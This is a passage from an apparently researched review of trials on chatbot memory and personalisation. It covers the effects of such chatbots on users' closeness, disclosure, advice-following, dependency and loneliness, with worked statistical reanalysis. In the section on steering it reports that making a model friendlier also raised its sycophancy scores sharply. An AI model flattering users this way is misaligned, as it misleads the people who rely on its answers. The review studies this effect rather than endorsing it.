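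The interactions, which compare how fast ratings rose in each arm, are somewhat safer evidence than the gaps between arms. If the instructions shifted ratings by the same amount every day, they would change how high an arm's ratings were but not how fast they rose. Comparing the two personalised arms with each other is safer still, because both chatbots had the same principles for personalising.

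The gap in advice uptake narrowed over the week. In the linear model, the gap at the last session was about 0.19 points in the survey arm and 0.26 in the memory arm, though only the survey arm's change was significant. These ratings record what people said they would do. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people afterwards whether they had followed a chatbot's advice, which is still self-report but at least concerns past behaviour.

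### What participants reported and what they typed

Akbulut and colleagues measured self-disclosure by asking participants about it and by having a language model count the disclosures in what they typed, and the results seemed to disagree. There was no detectable difference between the arms in how intimate or deep participants rated each conversation, or in their answers to a final questionnaire about whether they had discussed things such as their deepest feelings or what they felt guilty about. But the language model's count rose by 0.156 per session with the generic chatbot and by a further 0.096 per session with memory (p = 0.011), which is about 60% faster.

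Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the count by dividing each message into statements and sorting them into feelings, opinions, personal experiences and facts about the speaker. Akbulut and colleagues checked the model's counts against those of two human raters on 65 passages from other collections of text, including counselling conversations and confessions on Reddit. The model's counts differed from the raters' by about as much as the raters' differed from each other, or slightly more. This is a reasonable check of the method, though none of the passages came from the trial.

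The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. Self-reported intimacy also rose slightly faster in the memory arm, by 0.04 points per session with a standard error of 0.03, so there may have been a real increase that the trial was too imprecise to confirm. The disclosure count also includes statements that aren't intimate, such as "That movie is terrible," which counts because it is an opinion. The extra disclosures in the memory arm were mainly opinions and personal experiences. A person whose chatbot remembers her quarrel with her sister may report what happened next, which adds to the count without making the conversation more intimate.

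Researchers often prefer logs because people report their own behaviour inaccurately. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their screen time came within 5% of what their devices recorded. The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Studies using device logs typically find low or no correlation between screen time and wellbeing, while studies that report a link have mostly relied on self-reports.

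Changes in usage logs can also have more than one explanation. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day study of a companion chatbot, the number of characters per turn fell by about 4.3% a day, which compounds to a drop of more than 40% by the end. Participants may have been losing interest, or they may have learned how little they needed to type. The study fitted a daily slope and also compared the second week with the first, which is useful because a straight line can hide a change that happens in the first few days and then stops. Logs don't record how close users feel to a chatbot, so researchers have to ask them.

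### What a null result rules out

Most comparisons between the arms found no significant difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* warns that this is not evidence that there was no difference. The confidence interval shows how large a difference remains possible.

Take the average closeness in the survey and generic arms. The survey arm was 0.062 points higher, and the test statistic $z$, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, was 0.47. The standard error is therefore

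$$0.062 / 0.47 \approx 0.132$$

and the 95% interval is

$$0.062 \pm 1.96 \times 0.132 \approx -0.20 \text{ to } +0.32$$

So the data are compatible with the survey profile making people feel slightly less close to the chatbot, making no difference, or adding 0.32 points. An increase of 0.32 points would be modest on a seven-point scale, about as much as two days of exposure added.

The trial measured the effect of exposure far more precisely than the gap between arms. The standard error for the change per session was 0.02, less than a sixth of the 0.132 for the gap between arms. The model estimates the effect of exposure by comparing each person with herself on other days. To estimate the gap between arms, it has to compare different people, who vary a great deal in how close they feel to any chatbot.

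In an equivalence test, researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about, then test whether they can reject effects at least that large in either direction (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses ±0.20 standard deviations as the limit. If the whole 90% interval falls within the limits, researchers can call the effect practically negligible. Akbulut and colleagues chose a smallest effect of interest, $d = 0.30$, but used it only to plan the size of the trial. Their published figures are enough for a rough equivalence test.

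For closeness, the answer depends on what 0.30 means. Akbulut and colleagues calculated their published effect sizes by dividing each estimate by the residual standard deviation, which is the spread of $\varepsilon_{it}$ in the model. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* describes this quantity as the variability within a participant from one measurement to the next. It leaves out the differences between people, which for closeness are much larger. The published figures imply a residual standard deviation of about 0.77 points. The arm averages had standard errors of about 0.094 with roughly 331 people in each arm, so the spread between people was about

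$$0.094 \times \sqrt{331} \approx 1.7$$

points. The same gap therefore looks more than twice as large in the paper's units as in ordinary ones.

Other researchers include the differences between people in the standard deviation they divide by. *Effects of discontinuation of serotonergic antidepressants prior to psilocybin therapy*, a study of treatments for depression, adds the participant variance to the residual variance before taking the square root. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, divide by the square root of the sum of all the variances in the model. They show that the choice can change the effect size tenfold. In their example, people recognised words 16 milliseconds faster after seeing a similar string of letters. The effect size was 0.087 when they counted all the variation and 0.87 when they averaged each person's responses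 first.

In the closeness example, the 90% interval runs from about −0.16 to +0.28 points:

| Standard deviation used | What $d = 0.30$ equals | Is the 90% interval inside the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual (0.77 points) | 0.23 points | No |
| Between people (1.7 points) | 0.51 points | Yes |

The second row is probably closer to what Akbulut and colleagues had in mind when they planned the trial. They wanted at least a 90% chance of detecting the smallest effect with 380 people per arm. With their actual sample, the chance of a significant result for closeness would have been only about 40% if the true gap were 0.23 points, even before any correction for multiple tests, and about 97% if it were 0.51 points. Falling short of the planned 1,140 participants therefore mattered little, but the planned 0.30 isn't directly comparable with the effect sizes in the results. The survey profile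 probably didn't change average closeness by as much as 0.30 ordinary standard deviations, though smaller effects remain possible.

The paperclip test is easier to interpret because each person took it only once, so the two kinds of standard deviation are the same. The standard deviation was about 2.4 suggestions, so the smallest effect of interest is about 0.7 of a suggestion. The 90% intervals for both personalised arms were roughly −0.2 to +0.5, which is within that limit. This is fairly good evidence that five days of personalised advice had at most a small effect on how many bad suggestions about paperclips people accepted. People might rely on a familiar chatbot quite differently when making a serious personal decision, such as whether to leave a spouse.

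### Many outcomes and one surviving difference

When researchers test many outcomes, some will look significant by luck. Akbulut and colleagues corrected their preregistered results with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the $k$-th smallest by

$$m / k$$

where $m$ is the number of tests. After a small adjustment to keep them in order, the results are called q-values. If researchers accept only results with $q$ below 0.05, then on average no more than about 5% of the effects they report should be false.

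Only one difference between a personalised arm and the generic arm remained significant after this correction, in how comfortable participants were asking human experts for advice. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort fell over the week in the generic and memory arms but stayed about the same in the survey arm. The difference between the survey and generic arms was 0.30 points on a seven-point scale ($q$ = 0.030). A similar difference in comfort with asking friends, 0.25 points, narrowly missed significance ($q$ = 0.073).

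The 0.30 is slightly misleading, because the model measured it relative to comfort with asking chatbots. On that question the survey arm scored 0.07 points below the generic arm, so its advantage on experts alone was about

$$0.30 - 0.07 = 0.23$$

points. Akbulut and colleagues had also planned a separate model for each type of adviser and switched to a combined one. They disclose the change and give a sensible reason for it, that they wanted to test formally whether the effects differed between advisers, but it means that the one surviving difference came from an analysis they hadn't preregistered.

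They suggest that a chatbot that draws on survey answers seems recognisably a machine, so it doesn't feel like a replacement for a human adviser, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a person. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how human the chatbots seemed. They also didn't compare the other arms with people who used no chatbot, so the reported fall in comfort might have happened simply because participants had spent a week thinking about their most difficult relationships.

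The remaining results were exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple comparisons. They include the disclosure counts, the advice ratings and a set of questions about social norms. In all three arms, participants became more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Acceptance of telling a chatbot intimate things rose most, by 0.74 points. But participants in the personalised arms ended up less accepting of seeking advice than those in the generic arm, by 0.22 points with memory (p = 0.003) and 0.15 with the survey profile (p = 0.044). This runs counter to the expectation that personalisation speeds up acceptance of chatbots as advisers. Across about thirty uncorrected comparisons, one or two would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Eight did, so they are unlikely all to be due to chance, but some could be, and the difference in instructions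 could explain several.

### Who finished, and what they could do

Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five. Akbulut and colleagues analysed 992 of these, excluding seven who had failed both attention checks. People who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave, which would make the average rise in closeness look larger. But too few people left for this to explain the whole rise. To cancel the rise, closeness among the 108 who left would have had to fall by nearly 1.4 points from each session to the next, or almost the full width of the scale across all five sessions.

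Dropout could more easily distort the small gaps between arms. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout rates (p = 0.22), but people may leave different arms for different reasons even when the rates are equal. If the 10% who left one arm would have scored an average of one point lower than the 10% who left another, leaving them out would shift the comparison by 0.1 points, more than the estimated gap in closeness between the survey and generic arms. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking dropouts to complete the final questionnaire anyway and analysing everyone they randomised.

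Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that assigning topics made the conversations less natural, and that people who chose to use a chatbot would steer the conversations more freely. Because the schedule was fixed, the trial also couldn't show whether memory makes people open the app more often or stay longer. If personalisation harms people mainly by encouraging heavier use, a trial that holds use constant will miss most of the harm.

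The results may also depend on the wording of the instructions and on the limited information the chatbots had. The chatbots worked from what participants had stated and had no instructions to infer anything more, while a commercial system might draw on users' emails or guess at traits they never mentioned. Even in the final session, the chatbot in the memory arm had notes on only four earlier conversations.

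## Trials that last a month or check back weeks later

In a month-long trial, a chatbot can store more conversations than in a week-long one, and slow effects on users have more time to appear. In the four-week trial that Kirk and colleagues ran in 2025, the chatbot's memory covered up to 19 earlier conversations by the last session, compared with four in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues.

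Researchers can also run a delayed follow-up, in which they stop the conversations and question people again later. Zhao and colleagues did so two weeks after their experiment on giving up AI assistants. People who had taken the 14-day break were still less lonely than those who had taken the one-day break (β = −0.164, p = 0.016), and the gap was wider than at the end of the break. But only 442 of the original 625 participants answered, and those who had taken the long break may still have been using AI somewhat less. If so, some of the difference came from their lower AI use at the time and not from a lasting effect of the break.

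### Three experiments on the same people

Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up for the four-week trial, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. They talked to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomised three features of these conversations independently:

- The chatbot either had memory of earlier conversations or started afresh each day.
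- Participants chose topics from a menu that covered either their emotional and personal lives or debates about UK policy.
- The chatbot sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly, at one of five levels.

This factorial design gives 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. Those groups are small, but researchers seldom need to compare them with each other. To measure the effect of memory, they compare all 999 people who had it with all 997 who didn't. Both halves contain the same mixture of topics and levels of friendliness, so those influences cancel out. The researchers then divide the same people by topic to measure its effect. Three separate trials with the same precision would have needed about three times as many participants.

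The drawback is that each effect is an average over the other conditions. Suppose memory made people four points lonelier with a friendly chatbot and had no effect with a cold one. The trial would report an effect of about two points, which is wrong for both. Researchers can check for this by testing an interaction, the difference between the two effects, but they can't measure it as precisely. For two features with two versions each, $n$ participants and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard errors are

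$$\text{SE}_{\text{effect}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so measuring the interaction equally well takes four times as many people. Even a trial of this size could miss a modest harm that occurs only when a chatbot is both friendly and equipped with memory.

### The dose of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by altering the model's internal workings. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. They trained one more such list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. Adding the vector to the model's own numbers produces more jokes, claims of feelings and signs of interest in the user, while subtracting it makes the replies colder and more formal.

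A multiplier, λ, sets how much of the vector the software adds to the model. At λ = 1 it adds one full copy, at λ = −1 it subtracts one, and at λ = 0 it leaves the model unchanged. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a separate test with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the chatbot seemed rose linearly with λ. The researchers estimate that the median model companies released in 2025 corresponds to λ = 0.28.

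Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them with their own requests. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to "act more like a tool" or to talk like a close friend. Models that had only instructions moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points.

Steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. An apparent effect of friendliness could therefore be partly due to sycophancy. This doesn't bias the comparison of memory with no memory, because both halves of the trial had the same mix of steering strengths.

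### What memory changed

In the memory condition, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, including facts about the user, feelings, past advice and anything the chatbot had claimed about itself. The steered model received these summaries and an instruction to use them. As in the five-day trial, the comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the information and the instruction.

Each week, as a manipulation check, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations. The average was 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without it, so people clearly noticed. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues measured psychosocial health before and after the month with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connections.

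| Outcome | Memory | Emotional topics | Relationship-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | No detectable effect | +0.55 (not significant) | +7.40 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | No detectable effect | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| More like a friend than a tool (0–100) | +2.98 | +5.72 | +14.48 |
| AI seems conscious (0–100) | +4.53 | +5.42 | +11.01 |

The relationship-seeking column compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

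The null result on health is more informative than most. Kirk and colleagues give only the p-values for memory, which were all above 0.5, but their other figures are enough to estimate an interval for emotional health. The comparison between topics also splits the participants in half, and its 95% interval runs from −0.11 to −0.01 standard deviations, which implies a standard error of about 0.026. The standard error for memory should be about the same. A p-value above 0.5 means that the estimate lies within 0.67 standard errors of zero, so the interval reaches no further in either direction than about

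$$0.67 \times 0.026 + 1.96 \times 0.026 \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations. The five-day trial was designed to detect effects of 0.30, so this is a much tighter limit. Four weeks of this kind of memory very probably left average emotional health almost unchanged.

An average can still hide serious harm to a few people. If memory had left one user in fifty worse off by one standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.02 standard deviations. The participants were also a cross-section of the public, and most had not used AI for companionship in the past year.

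Memory did change how people saw the chatbot. Participants whose chatbot had memory placed it 2.98 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend (95% interval 0.47 to 5.50), although on average people still saw it as more of a tool. They also rated AI assistants in general as seeming 4.53 points more conscious, so experience with one chatbot affected people's impression of others. On separate questions about whether AI really is conscious, Kirk and colleagues report a rise of 4.93 points with relationship-seeking models.

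The shift towards "friend" appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same. If more memories meant a stronger effect, the shift should have kept growing as the summaries accumulated. Whether it is harmful depends on how it affects people's behaviour. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may tell it more or trust it more, but a change of three points in 100 is unlikely to affect behaviour much on its own.

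### When a chatbot without memory seems to have one

Participants whose chatbot had no memory still gave it some credit for remembering. In this group, relationship-seeking models scored 13.2 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones, about a quarter of the 50.6-point difference that real memory made. A warm "How have you been?" may be enough to suggest that a chatbot remembers the user.

This complicates the baseline. The chatbot without memory has no information about users, but they may still find it personal. If the harm comes from feeling known, a friendly chatbot without memory already causes some of it, so comparing it with a chatbot that has memory will understate the total. The baseline works as intended if the harm comes from what the chatbot does with the information, such as bringing up an old grievance.

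Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion may explain why memory had so little effect. If they are right, memory should matter less with friendly models than with cold ones, because friendly models already seem to remember. The factorial design can test this, but it estimates interactions less precisely than main effects. The illusion can't be the whole explanation, because people still noticed a large difference between models with and without memory.

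The choice of topics may also have limited the effect of memory. Half the participants debated government policy with a chatbot that always argued in favour. Remembering what someone said about one policy is of little use in a debate about a different one the next day. An average over both kinds of topic could therefore understate the effect of memory when people talk about their own lives.

### The people who talked only once

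Kirk and colleagues compared the daily participants with the 1,506 people who had a single 30- to 40-minute session and a final survey about a month later. They did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty. People who sign up for a daily task may have more free time, or need the money more, than people who sign up for a single session. Adjusting for health at the start removes some of these differences, but not differences in how people's health would have changed over the month anyway.

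In a comparison that Kirk and colleagues didn't randomise, people who debated policy for a month ended with slightly better emotional health than those who had talked once, by 0.09 standard deviations. (The printed interval is 0.08 to 0.25, which isn't centred on 0.09, so at least one of these numbers looks like a misprint.) People who discussed their feelings for a month did no better than the single-session group, with a difference of 0.01. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time that could have gone to something more helpful, but this relies on the non-randomised comparison. The finding that emotional topics left people slightly worse off than policy debates is much more reliable because it comes from random assignment.

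The single-session study also randomly assigned participants to topics and doses, so another approach is to compare the effects within each study. Relationship-seeking raised the belief that AI really is conscious by 4.93 points after a month of daily sessions, and by a non-significant 0.88 points in the single-session study. Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing this belief takes repeated interactions. But they asked the daily group straight after the final session and the single-session group a month after their only one, so a single session might have had an effect that faded before they measured it.

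The single-session study says nothing about memory, because the chatbot had no earlier conversation to remember.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction, for example, a person may want a drug more while enjoying it less. A study that measures only how much people enjoy a chatbot could miss a growing dependence on it.

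Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every session by asking how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting once a week by asking how much people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for relationship-seeking models and risen for relationship-avoiding ones. Over the same month, sadness at the end of the week rose by 1.92 points a week across the trial, and faster with relationship-seeking models.

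These results are a good reason to measure several times. A one-day trial would have overestimated how much people enjoy a friendly chatbot, and companies that train models on first impressions may make the same mistake. A single measurement at the end would have shown a small advantage but not the decline.

The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking, because there were only four weekly readings and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. That could be an ordinary reaction to something ending. Kirk and colleagues also used a behavioural measure. After finishing all the other tasks, participants could end the study immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye.

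Looking at each person's trend, Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they describe as signals of dependency formation. This sounds alarming, but their other figures show that 41.1% of people liked the chatbot less over time and 68.2% wanted it more. If the two had been unrelated, the share with both would have been

$$0.411 \times 0.682 \approx 28\%$$

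so the combination was less common than coincidence would produce.

The comparison between doses is better evidence because it relies on random assignment. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when the relationship-seeking model also discussed emotional topics. Kirk and colleagues tested friendliness, topic and their combination this way. The same data could show whether memory has a similar effect, which the null result for memory's effect on liking doesn't settle.

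### One conversation, and a question weeks later

Advice can affect people long after the conversation that produced it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, then questioned roughly 95% of them again two to three weeks later.

Before the conversation, everyone completed questionnaires and answered questions about their health, career or relationships. Most participants then asked the chatbot for advice on the area they had chosen. Luettgau and colleagues assigned them to eight groups in a factorial design, which varied whether the chatbot received the participant's answers, how strongly its instructions stressed safety, and whether those instructions called for specific actions. A ninth group discussed hobbies or interests with a chatbot that had no such instructions.

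At the follow-up, 77.7% of people whose chatbot had their information said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot did not. The 95% interval for this 4.1-point difference, roughly 0.2 to 8 points, only just excludes zero. The personalised chatbot did not give more advice per message, so the difference wasn't due to people having a longer list to choose from. In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed advice.

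Whether this effect is good depends on the advice. Personalisation could help if the chatbot suggests things that suit the person's life, but it could presumably also make someone more likely to follow a bad suggestion. The trial could not test that, because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Participants weren't much more careful when the stakes were high. More than 60% still said they had followed advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes.

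The result seems to conflict with the five-day trial, where people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice after the first session. But the two trials used different instructions, and Akbulut and colleagues asked about intentions, not past behaviour.

Personalisation also appeared to improve wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into one score and measured its change since the start. At the follow-up, the change was 0.05 points more favourable for people whose chatbot had their information than for those whose chatbot did not (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). But the difference between personalised advice and the hobby conversation was almost exactly zero (−0.06 to 0.06).

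Both results can hold because the comparisons have different baselines. If $P$, $N$ and $H$ are the average changes with personalised advice, non-personalised advice and hobby conversations, then

$$P - H = (P - N) + (N - H)$$

$$0.00 = 0.05 + (-0.05)$$

The last number follows from the other two and means that people who received non-personalised advice ended slightly worse off than people who had talked about hobbies. Averaging the two advice groups gives a gap of about −0.025 from the hobby group, which is consistent with the −0.02 that Luettgau and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper. Discussing a personal problem seems to have left people slightly worse off, and personal information seems to have reduced that effect.

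The 0.05 is relevant to a company that already offers advice, while the zero is relevant to someone deciding whether to discuss a troubled marriage or gardening with a chatbot. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether either kind of conversation was better than not using one.

An improvement of 0.05 is very small. If the two wellbeing scores are on similar scales, it is also consistent with the four-week trial, which did not rule out an effect of memory of up to about 0.07. Luettgau and colleagues note that their chatbot was given only survey answers, and that one with a long history of conversations might have a larger effect.

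Without the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues would have reported a harm that didn't last. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received advice scored 0.09 points below the hobby group (−0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### A chatbot that knows how the user slept

In both of those trials, the comparison chatbot had no information about the user. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots that remembered past conversations, but only one also had data from a ring that tracked the user's sleep, heart rate and activity. Sixty adults from a university community, 30 in each group, talked to one of the chatbots every other day for four weeks. Both chatbots suggested exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches practical skills for handling stress.

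The ring recorded about 160 measures a day. Software compared each day with the person's own average, and a language model cautiously described the changes for the chatbot. For example, the chatbot told one user who felt guilty about a few unproductive days that a body showing signs of stress and poor recovery would make anyone's outlook more fragile. The user replied that they had used their energy sightseeing with a partner.

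In a final questionnaire, 44.4% of participants with the ring praised how well the chatbot tailored its replies, compared with 14.3% of the others. More of them also said it had changed how they reflected on stress (69.0% compared with 46.4%), though this difference was not significant. They didn't rate the chatbot's recommendations any better, and most people in both groups found them generic or repetitive.

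On a 40-point scale, average stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 with the ring and from 22.4 to 21.6 without it. Over 12 sessions, the decline was about 2.3 points greater with the ring, with a 95% interval from 4.8 points greater to 0.1 points smaller. The result is compatible with a useful benefit and with no benefit. The study was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect, as it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations.

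Shimgekar and colleagues also did not assign people at random. Which group people joined depended on which flyer they responded to, one of which invited them to try a smart ring, and on how many rings were available. The ring group started out somewhat more stressed. People with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average next time, so part of the ring group's improvement might have happened anyway. Wearing a ring may also make people pay more attention to their sleep, regardless of what the chatbot does with the data.

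The transcripts show that the comparison chatbot had a summary of past conversations but barely used it, mentioning an earlier event in 0.5% of sessions and an earlier technique in 2.1%. One person in this group wished that the chatbot had long-term memory, although it already did. The study therefore comes closer than Shimgekar and colleagues intended to comparing a chatbot that has personal data with one that has no visible memory. Asking users what they noticed, as Kirk and colleagues did, and also checking what the chatbot mentioned would be a better manipulation check than doing either alone.

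The study mostly measured possible benefits and did not measure dependence or lost human contact, but it did find some ways such a chatbot can go wrong. Almost half of the participants with the ring reported sensor or tracking problems. The chatbot told one participant who had slept well that they had not. Participants with the ring also wrote less about their stress, and Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the data may have replaced some of the participants' own reflection.

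### Dose, realism and length

| | Kirk and colleagues | Luettgau and colleagues | Shimgekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information added | Summaries of past conversations | Survey answers | Ring data, on top of summaries |
| Random assignment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dose | 20 conversations of 5–10 minutes | One conversation of 20 minutes | 13 sessions |
| Last measurement | After the final session | 2–3 weeks after the conversation | After the final session |
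| Outcomes | Liking, attachment, health, beliefs about AI | Following advice, wellbeing | Stress, mood, experience of the chatbot |

The length of a trial is a poor guide to how much people used the chatbot. Daily conversations in the four-week trial totalled 100 to 200 minutes, compared with 75 to 100 minutes in the five-day trial. The extra weeks gave the chatbot's memory more separate days to draw on and gave people more time to change, but participants still had far less exposure than someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening.

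Each study is realistic in a different way. Luettgau and colleagues used a popular commercial model and let people bring a real problem, but participants did not return for more conversations, whereas users of a product with memory normally would. Participants in the ring study talked about whatever had stressed them that day, but they returned on a schedule. Kirk and colleagues had the most control but the least natural conversations, because topics came from a menu and the researchers had altered the model for the experiment.

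None of the three trials kept the chatbot's memory on for a month, ended the conversations and then tested people again weeks later. A trial that did all of this would show whether people go back to seeing AI as they did before, and whether the sadness at losing a chatbot lasts.

Most longer trials were designed to answer other questions. *AI for Proactive Mental Health (2026)* reports a semester-long randomised trial in which loneliness fell faster in the intervention group than in the control group. The trial measured the effect of the whole intervention, so it can't isolate the effect of personalisation. Shimgekar and colleagues cite an eight-week study that compared a sleep chatbot using ring data against a baseline chatbot, but it had only 16 participants.

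*MemUse (2026)* comes closest to a longer trial of memory. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people used an AI diary companion called Luke, completing 1,872 sessions and rating their satisfaction after each one. The software randomly assigned each session to one of seven kinds of memory. One provided only a summary of past conversations, and the other six added different amounts of information to that summary, so every session included some memory.

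Changing a chatbot's memory from session to session can show which kind of memory people prefer at the time, but not how using one kind for months would affect them. By February, all 40 participants had used much the same mix, so researchers could not attribute any change in their lives to a particular kind.

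## Measuring effects beyond a month

Most researchers cannot afford to pay people to use an assigned chatbot for a year. They can instead follow people who chose their own chatbots, but then lose the benefits of random assignment. Companies can avoid much of this difficulty because they decide who gets a feature and when.

### Following the same people for a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Each time, participants said how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots over the previous four months for social purposes, such as company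 or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use.

A single survey might show that isolated people use chatbots more, but not which came first. With repeated surveys, researchers can fit a lagged model, which uses people's answers in one survey to predict their answers in the next. In its simplest form, with $L$ for loneliness and $C$ for chatbot use, it has two equations:

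$$L_{i,t+1} = a L_{it} + b C_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$$C_{i,t+1} = c C_{it} + d L_{it} + \eta_{it}$$

The first equation includes current loneliness, so $b$ compares people who are equally lonely now but use chatbots to different extents. If $b$ is positive, the heavier users tend to be lonelier four months later. The second equation covers the reverse direction, and a positive $d$ means lonelier people later use chatbots more.

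This version can confuse lasting differences between people with changes in one person. People who have always been rather lonely and always used chatbots a lot raise $b$, even if neither has ever affected the other. Researchers can deal with this by giving each person their own average and modelling departures from it. They can then test whether a person who uses a chatbot more than usual is lonelier than usual at the next survey.

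Using a single question about emotional isolation, Folk and Dunn found evidence that isolation predicted later chatbot use and that chatbot use predicted later isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the discrepancy to social connection being part of a person's more stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect a chatbot to reshape.

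Measurement error may also explain the result. A single question measures isolation imprecisely, so two people who give the same answer may not be equally isolated. The one who uses chatbots more is probably more isolated, since isolation leads people to chatbots. Four months later she will probably still be more isolated, and this will appear in the model as an effect of her chatbot use. The broader measure should suffer less from this problem, and it showed no significant effect of chatbot use.

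Lagged models also can't rule out a third cause that arises between surveys. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, such as moving house or a breakup, and Hedrih reports that these did not predict later increases in chatbot use. That makes them an unlikely explanation, but a friendship that slowly fades may not count as a major life event. The surveys were also four months apart. If a man became isolated in January and turned to a chatbot in March, his April survey would record both, and the model couldn't show which came first.

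About a third of the participants completed only one or two surveys. Those who answered only once can't be used to estimate change. The estimates will also be biased if the people who became loneliest were the most likely to stop answering.

If chatbot use makes people lonelier, it may do so by replacing activities that would have made them less lonely. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

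### Reddit posts and chat logs

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, avoided a long wait by using existing Reddit posts and comments. They identified 3,451 users who had mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum about Replika. They took each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the start date, then collected everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

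The researchers formed three comparison groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in general forums but not about AI. To match similar people across groups, they estimated each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with that person's history would be a Replika user. The score drew on how often people posted, the words they used and earlier signs of distress. The researchers then sorted people into bands by score and compared Replika users with others in the same band.

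After bands with too few people were dropped, 1,984 Replika users remained. The largest remaining difference between the groups on any matched characteristic was 0.23 standard deviations, just inside the study's limit of 0.25. That limit is conventional but loose for this subject, because the randomised trials have mostly found effects on wellbeing well below 0.23.

Yuan and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users:

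$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{Replika}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

Comparing how much each group changed removes any fixed difference between the groups and anything that affected them equally, such as a gloomy winter. It assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika.

The researchers measured distress with software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and similar subjects. The figures below seem to be percentage points, so 0.58 means about six more posts in every thousand.

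| Posts that express | Against other chatbots | Against voice assistants | Against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

Almost all the changes point towards harm. The paper also gives relative differences between the matched groups, which sound far more dramatic but are less consistent. By this measure, Replika users expressed 91% more loneliness than users of other chatbots, but 20% less anxiety than voice-assistant users.

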